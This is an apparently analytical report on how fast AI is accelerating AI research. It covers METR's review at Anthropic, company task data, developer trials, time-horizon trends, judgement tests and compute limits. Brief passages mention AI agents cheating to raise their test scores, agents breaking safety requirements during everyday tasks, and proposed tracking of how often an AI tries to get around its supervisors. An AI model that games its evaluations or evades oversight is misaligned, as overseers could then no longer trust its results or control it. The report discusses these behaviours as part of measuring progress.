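Speeding up engineering at an AI company speeds up AI progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering at a leading company is 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that AI progress is only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better software also depends on computing power for experiments. Better software accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. A given speed-up in AI progress therefore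 implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' daily work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

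METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff came to hold this view, but they disagreed and remained very uncertain.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

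Some of the newest points on the chart represent models the public has never used. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists three, which finished training between July and October. Without these models, the data could show a single leap with the Claude Mythos models and otherwise ordinary progress. Such a leap might never happen again, while a steeper trend would make all later advances arrive sooner. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a leap and a change of slope. This version also fitted the data well, and progress after the leap was still 1.63 times as fast as before it.

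Other choices affect the estimate more. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the test results, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's scores for the earlier period may be too low, which would mean that part of the doubling isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, and the 1.4 would then be misleading. Nobody outside Anthropic has enough data to choose between these explanations.

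The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, where AI learns fastest, so progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a full-year average would understate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can speed up without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Claude Mythos Preview's leap in capability may not have depended on help from AI either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement, apparently Anthropic's, that staff made the advances behind the model without significant help from the AI available at the time.

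METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it has lasted.

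This argument is reasonable, but a company can have several breakthroughs in a row. The public version omits most of the rest of METR's reasoning, so the 80% is best read as an informed opinion.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In interviews, staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made contributions entirely on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

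### From a doubling to the figure of 1.7

To use METR's finding in their model, Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speed-up that comes from AI alone. From the doubling and the 80% share, they inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the result if AI contributed 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, which makes its part 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and that of the other causes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Taking 80% of the extra pace instead would give 1.8.

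By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4 from the comparison across companies implies 1.3. A speed-up of 1.3 would have surprised the forecasters much less. However, the 80% share for AI was a guess about a doubling, and it might be different if the true acceleration were smaller.

Another 1.7 figure, from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, causes confusion. It means that progress was 1.7 times as fast from all causes, not just AI. METR got 1.9 on the same index because it included newer models.

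Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to AI research is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even they hadn't expected so large an effect this soon, but it can still be strong evidence for a short timeline, because few people who expected slow change would have predicted that AI would nearly double the pace of a leading company's research by 2026.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

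Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the productivity of people at Anthropic from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through larger training runs and through better software, which gets more out of the same chips. METR found that training runs were not growing faster than before, so all of the extra progress must come from software. To double the overall rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it normally supplies two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

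Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, a company would therefore need four to nine times as much labour to improve software two to three times as fast. Several months of fast progress have also used up more of the easy ideas than usual. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now lets researchers work very roughly ten times as fast.

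Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but METR gave those polls very little weight, so the agreement offers little reassurance. The tenfold figure is also hard to accept because, under the bottleneck formula, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of what researchers do, including much of the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

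Perhaps labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI helps with judgement more than Anthropic's description suggests. Either would make an explosion easier to sustain. Part of the acceleration might also come from something other than AI, which would make METR's finding less important.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version, the company crosses this threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason for the speedup. By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

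In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

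At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds less to METR's measurement than the headline suggests. The company has a reason not to declare the threshold met, since doing so commits it to expensive security work, but it may also want to look as if it is pulling ahead because it is about to sell shares. In response to METR, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote more cautiously that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development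 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures task completion rather than the overall pace of progress. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

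The doubling in seven months may understate the improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and tend to try harder ones as the agents get better. But 46% is still modest. Even if a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and checking the results took no time, removing that share of the work would make the researcher less than twice as fast. Failed attempts may also save some time, but people have to find the failures first.

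The bottleneck pattern predicts the large difference between types of task. If a project needs both monitoring and difficult code, the difficult code will hold it up. But we would also see this difference partway through an explosion, when AI has mastered some tasks and not yet others. The next few readings for the weakest categories will therefore be more informative than the average. If the 25% figure rises as fast as the average did, the bottleneck was temporary.

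Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in AI progress when it looked in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

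Google DeepMind's report of steady progress is the best evidence that a company can write most of its code with AI without speeding up. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because the companies use different models and organise their work differently. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Google DeepMind gained much less from AI than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and as agents. If that is the reason, the company should speed up as its models improve. If it still reports steady progress after its agents have caught up with Anthropic's, that explanation will be wrong and Anthropic will look more like an exception.

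On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be true if AI began to help substantially only with the newest models. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and more frequent releases don't prove faster progress. A new reading of the index would show whether anything had changed since October.

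### Experiments with programmers

No company can observe what it would have achieved without AI, but researchers can estimate the difference with a randomised trial, at least for small pieces of work. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could use AI, they took about 20% longer, using tools from February to June 2025. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still thought it had saved them 20%.

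METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It implied a speed-up of 18% for developers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the result was unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the other half only 10% faster. If the first group refuses to join, the trial will find a 10% speed-up however carefully METR assigns the tasks.

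METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who applied. The time per task had become hard to define because some developers had begun to run several agents at once. If a developer starts three tasks together and all three finish an hour later, each took an hour by the clock, but the developer spent only one hour in total.

So experiments became less useful just as the tools became good enough to make the results interesting. The original 20% slowdown is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026, but the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still relevant because much of the newer evidence is self-reported. In METR (2026), a survey from May, technical workers reported a median threefold speed-up from AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable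 in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the developers in the trial. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Counting code is a way to measure the speedup without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) argued that standard economic models would imply that researchers' output had more than doubled, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed. A reader replying to Kwa questioned whether code had kept its value. In the reader's experience, easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Much of the extra code may have gone into ideas that people wouldn't have bothered to try before.

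### What else companies could measure

Because these methods have different faults, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposes using many at once. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) lists 14 measures, including familiar ones such as tests of AI on research tasks, randomised trials and staff surveys, and less familiar ones concerning how a company spends its money and time.

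One measure is the capital share, the part of the research budget spent on computing power and other equipment instead of staff. If AI is replacing researchers, this share should rise. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so interpreting it also requires data on headcount and how a company divides its chips between experiments, training and customers.

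A record of how researchers spend their time would be particularly useful for telling the four patterns apart. If researchers spend more and more time on the same few tasks that AI can't do, there is a bottleneck. If new tasks keep appearing, the work for people is expanding. If researchers have steadily less to do and progress doesn't slow, AI is replacing them.

Chan and colleagues also want to know whether people can keep up with the AI. They define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Companies could track it by recording which important decisions they leave to AI, what AI systems may do without permission, how many errors reviewers miss and how often an AI tries to get around its supervisors. Tracking safety teams separately would show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which an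 average speed-up would not show. This matters a great deal for how safe a short timeline would be.

### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

A company could automate more of its research every year while its AI improved no faster than before. As ideas get harder to find, maintaining the same pace takes more and more effort. In the past, companies added that effort by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI could do the work of the new hires instead, and progress would continue at its usual rate with far fewer people involved.

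The same effect also shrinks a speed-up that has already happened. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, and a company's research effort normally doubles every year, so its efficiency does too. If AI doubles the company's effort once, on top of the usual growth, and then stops getting more helpful, progress is twice as fast as normal at first. After a year it is only a third faster than normal, and after two years a seventh faster.

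To keep progress at twice the old pace, effort in this example would have to double every six months instead of every year. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, which can't hire people fast enough to provide the extra growth, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. If progress stayed at twice the old pace through 2027, that would therefore show that AI was becoming much more useful to researchers, even though the chart of progress looked like a straight line.

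A rise in the share of research that AI does brings a company closer to not needing people, which is this report's definition of a short timeline. But only the pace of research can show whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

### Readings to watch for

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher who models intelligence explosions, updates strongly towards full automation arriving soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. In the loop that would drive an explosion, better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, but he is more worried about whether the second holds. A doubling of research speed rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent almost any speed-up, but the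 shortage could still limit progress later.

The table lists readings that would help to decide between the views. The amounts of notice are rough judgements.

| Reading | What it favours | Who would see it first | Notice before full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates well beyond twice the old pace, while the supply of chips grows as before | A short timeline and an explosion | The company and any reviewers it invites | Months to a year |
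| AI does more of the research each quarter, but the pace stays about the same | A short timeline without an explosion | The company | One to three years |
| Agents catch up at the tasks where they now do worst | A short timeline | The company, unless it publishes results by type of task | One to two years |
| The pace falls back towards the old rate although AI does more of the work | A fizzle | The company, then outsiders through public models | None needed for now |
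| Researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that AI can't do | An intermediate or long timeline | Staff, and outsiders in part through job advertisements | Several years |

Outsiders can see public models, published tests and job advertisements, but most of the important evidence comes from inside the companies. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long a company keeps its best model to itself, since a model that speeds up research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. This sign is ambiguous because safety tests can also delay a release.

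The public has had little notice so far. Anthropic's pace picked up in about October 2025, and the public learned METR's estimate 13 months later. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think is probable, METR's report came 2 to 14 months before it, which is less than the two years a law might take. If full automation takes until the end of 2030, the report came four years before it.

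Better tests might not give much more warning. Toner and colleagues arrange the skills AI research needs as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting research direction. When they wrote, they knew of no tests for the top two rungs, and they warn that AI may show little progress there until shortly before it can do everything on the ladder. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb each of the lower rungs instead. Hiring is likely to change later still, because a company could keep employing researchers long after they had nothing important left to do.

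## Can AI handle long and ill-defined work?

AI can't run AI research by itself until it can do the parts that take months and have no obvious right answer. In tests, AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks, and few people dispute the general trend. Forecasters who expect a short timeline think it will eventually extend to all work, while sceptics think the progress is on work that is easy to check and doubt that it will carry over to the rest.

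Their doubt comes from how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so every attempt has to be judged. A computer can judge a program or a proof quickly, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be whether gains on checkable work carry over to work that takes this long to judge. But Toner and colleagues report that some participants at the CSET workshop on automated research found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks.

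Data from other fields fit both views. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures time horizons outside software, mostly using existing test results. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several factors of ten across all valuable work. If horizons grow at the same rate in every field, a field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is less than seven doublings behind, or about two years at the latest rate. If horizons grow more slowly there, the gap will widen.

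### How METR gets to 27 hours

METR times people on its tasks, then runs each AI six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated to get its score. A long task in METR's sense is something like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

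The 50% in the definition is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

Most employers would want a success rate higher than 50%. Epoch AI notes that an early model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success had a horizon of only about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a slope of *b* = 1 in METR's formula. With the same slope, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 7 hours at 80%, 85 minutes at 95% and 16 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish the 99% figure because estimating it would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

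By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the newest models already failed at relatively few of the tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of the range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current pace.

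METR then added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

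### Extending the trend to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 times to get there from 27 hours. That takes about 22 months at the latest rate, or about 43 months at the seven-month doubling time reported in the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, if the slope of the curve hasn't changed.

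| Success required | Horizon now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | About 7 hours | Spring 2029 | September 2031 |

Three of these dates fall within a short timeline, and forecast models such as the AI Futures Project's have used such extrapolations. But the date a line crosses 2,000 hours isn't necessarily the date AI can do a researcher's job.

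A forecast based on time horizons could put human-level AI too late. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Horizons are measured against the people who succeed, so if half the skilled people who start a year-long project fail, an AI with a horizon of well under a year might already match skilled people at most work. People would not meet a standard that required an ever-longer horizon, and an AI might never meet it either.

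The dates could also be too early for other reasons. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's older set of tasks measured exactly what companies were training for. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, mainly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The new tasks ease this problem, but METR has to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones, because nobody is going to pay dozens of professionals to spend a year each on a test.

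*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as temperature does, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any point on the scale. The step from 27 hours to 54 may be smaller than the step from one hour to two if the AI only has to keep doing what it already does. It may also be much larger if projects that last for weeks depend on dealing with colleagues and changing the goal halfway through. We can't determine which is true from a straight line on METR's chart.

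### The same kind of work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents complete real research tasks, and the results look far worse than those on tests. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates of these task lengths based on METR's chart were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, and Naam says the gap is growing.

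Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time, so 27 hours by METR's measure could be less than three hours for an OpenAI researcher.

That is close to what OpenAI observes at 50% success. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If we treat each range as a single length near its middle and fit METR's curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach a working year around the end of 2030.

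At 80% success, the same fit gives a rise from about 13 minutes to only 16. The fit is imprecise because it uses only four numbers, and researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. Still, it agrees with Naam's finding and Narayanan's reliability measurements that agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on easier ones. So Naam is right that the charts don't measure dependable work in a real company. But his figures are much weaker evidence against the trend at 50% success, and an automated research loop might be able to use agents with that success rate if their failures were easy to detect.

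Detecting failures can take considerable effort. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's agents also struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, although they do fairly well at communication (69% success) and analysis (58%). METR found earlier that agents scored substantially lower when people assessed the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

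### The upper rungs of the research ladder

Toner and colleagues rank research skills roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Planning and judgement belong near the hardest end.

| Rung | What the work includes | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Coding, debugging, managing clusters of chips, designing chips | Models match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks |
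| Experiments | Setting them up, gathering data, analysing results | Nearly perfect scores at reproducing published work |
| Ideas | Proposing experiments and deciding what to conclude from them | Better than experts when progress has a clear measure |
| Strategy | Setting a direction, choosing priorities, coordinating a whole campaign | Poor at judging proposals, and few tests |

By the autumn of 2026 researchers had built at least two tests for the top two rungs, and the results pointed in opposite directions.

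*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't do better by programming faster. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, AI matched the best human attempts only around the middle of 2026.

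In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

With 92 pairs, guessing would give about 46 right answers, and the best model got about 55. Luck could move a score by ten percentage points in either direction, so we can't conclude that models have become worse judges or that they were ever much better than chance. The gap between models and people is more convincing, and a year of rapid progress in coding hasn't visibly closed it.

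Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. A model in TasteVal sees the results of its experiments, can recover from a bad guess, and works towards a measurable goal, whereas a model in TASTE has to predict which proposal is better without trying either. Researchers need both skills, but a company with plenty of computing power could rely more on experiments. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so somebody still has to make good choices before they start.

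METR's own judgement tasks gave results more like those of TASTE. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

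Users see some progress that these tests may miss. The journalist Kelsey Piper had Google's newest Gemini models run an experiment on how well AI writes detective fiction. She found that they picked out the right features of the results and sometimes suggested follow-ups she hadn't thought of, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). One satisfied user is weak evidence, but interpreting results is the kind of work on the third rung.

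### What the proofs in mathematics add

AI can now keep track of at least some very long pieces of reasoning. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that people had tried to prove since 1859. The first version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, Mowshowitz reports. The task can't be placed on METR's scale because no person had ever completed it, but the proof shows that 27 hours is not a general limit on what AI can do.

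The problem was hard and long but not messy. It was stated exactly from the start, and most of the relevant knowledge was in print. Nobody had to guess what a client wanted, and the checker could settle whether the proof was right.

An automatic checker can also make up for very low reliability. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%, and the checker picks out the proof. If the AI wrote 500 business plans, each with a 1% chance of being good, about five would be good, but a person would have to find them.

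AI research falls between these cases. Researchers can often judge a new training method by a number, such as how well the model predicts text, but each test may need expensive chips. The proofs should therefore raise our estimate of how well AI could do AI research more than our estimate of how well it could run a marketing department. They are weaker evidence that AI could decide which questions to use those chips on, as a head of research must, because the Riemann hypothesis was already a famous problem.

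### Learning on the job

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months. In January, Toner and colleagues described an AI model as able to use only what was in its training data or what somebody supplies for the task. It can keep written notes, but it doesn't build up skill from week to week as a person does. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

A related quality is sample efficiency, which is how much an AI can learn from a small amount of data. An AI that learned a new job from a few examples could move quickly from AI research into other fields, while one that needed thousands would have to wait for companies to collect them. AI companies have an advantage in automating their own research, because their researchers produce plenty of data about it. So poor learning on the job could delay the transformation of the economy by years but delay automated research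 much less.

Apart from METR's time horizons, Toner and colleagues found few measures of the broad abilities that research requires, including learning from experience. Experience can make an expert up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, which gives a rough idea of how much this ability matters. TasteVal tests it a little, because a model has to learn from one experiment before choosing the next, but only within a single project.

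A direct test would be to give an AI a hundred related tasks from one workplace, let it keep whatever it learned, and compare its results on the last ten with those of a fresh copy. If the results hardly differed, the AI's time horizon would still be that of someone new to the job. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027 is another test, which the public could watch. Passing wouldn't show much if the AI could do it only after training on thousands of similar games.

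### Emails, receipts and school runs

Office work and personal errands rarely take as long as METR's tasks, but they are still difficult for agents. ShellBench, a new test based on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, gives an AI a person's emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts, including outdated information and attempted scams. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

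The researchers ran every task three times. An agent that succeeds on two thirds of its attempts would pass all three runs on 67% of tasks if it always failed at the same ones, and on 30% if its failures were random. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

Many failures involved something nobody had stated. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended paying a bill twice or paying the wrong one in 40.3% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement, which a test of the result alone would have missed.

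People forget appointments and pay bills twice too, though surely less often. The software around the model also affected its score, and the researchers didn't test the model inside the companies' own consumer products, so ordinary users may get better results. But models of the same generation can finish programming tasks that take a person days, so length is evidently not the obstacle in these errands, which supports the sceptics, at least about everyday work.

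### Which results to wait for

At the current rate, METR's horizon will pass a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. Both sides expect roughly this kind of progress on checkable tasks, so reaching that mark would do little to settle their dispute. The results in the table would do more to settle it. The amounts of notice are rough judgements.

| Result | What it favours | Who can see it | Notice before full automation |
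|---|---|---|---|
| Models match experts at judging proposals and designing tests, in several independent studies | A short timeline | Anyone, although companies can test unreleased models first | Months to a year |
| The 80% horizon on companies' real research tasks starts to double as fast as the 50% horizon | A short timeline | The companies, and outsiders if they publish | One to two years |
| An agent improves steadily over months in one job without retraining | A short timeline, with faster change outside research | Companies and employers | One to two years |
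| Test horizons pass a month while agents still need help with most real tasks of a day | An intermediate or long timeline | Anyone, if companies keep publishing | Probably several years |
| Scores on judgement tests stay near chance through 2028 | An intermediate or long timeline | Anyone | Probably several years |

Scores for judgement could rise suddenly, as they seem to have done on TasteVal. If its trend was smooth, models went from half as efficient as the best human attempts to equally efficient in three months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member describes forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Within weeks, the forecasts for software engineering seemed much too low. A government that waits for models to match experts at judging research proposals may therefore have too little time left to pass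 a law.

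## Will chips, power and money keep growing?

AI has improved while companies have used several times as much computing power each year as the year before. They can't keep that up for long, so some forecasters expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later.

### The argument about 2030

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2025 that companies were using about four times as much computing power each year to train their leading models. Better software was also getting about three times as much out of that power each year, so effective compute was growing roughly 12-fold annually. Todd expected this to continue until about 2028, with money, electricity or chips running short between then and 2032. He expected researchers to become scarce too, because each improvement in software is harder to find than the last.

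Suppose AGI needs an unknown amount of effective compute, and each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of being enough. As long as effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the chance of reaching AGI is about 11% a year. If chips and software efficiency each improved by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost three years, and the annual chance would fall below 4%.

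Todd thought a transformation by around 2030 and a slowdown were about equally likely, though his estimate varied from day to day between 30% and 80%. If he is right, AGI would probably come either before the slowdown or long after it, which makes intermediate timelines less likely than they seem.

### Does progress follow computing power?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses the link between compute and progress as a formula:

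future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If growth in a company's computing power slowed from two doublings a year to one, its AI's time horizons would take twice as long to double. METR's latest doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and AI would reach a horizon of one working year in the second half of 2030 instead of autumn 2028. The delay would be greater for longer tasks and higher standards of reliability, because AI would spend more time improving at the slower rate before reaching them.

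The formula fits METR's findings at Anthropic poorly, because progress there sped up even though training runs didn't grow faster. The formula also implies that horizons would stop growing if the supply of chips did. That is too pessimistic, since companies can still improve their models using the chips they have. Compute has been a useful guide to progress, but it becomes less useful as AI does more of the research.

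### Why growth has to slow

The leading companies have been able to grow quickly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling every year while the world's tripled. If both companies kept outgrowing the world at that rate, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

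The world's supply has since grown more slowly, 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If supply kept growing at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling their compute, they would need the entire supply by around the end of 2029.

After that, they could keep up the pace only if the whole industry did too. Epoch AI calculates that investment would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's American economy. That is hard to imagine unless AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

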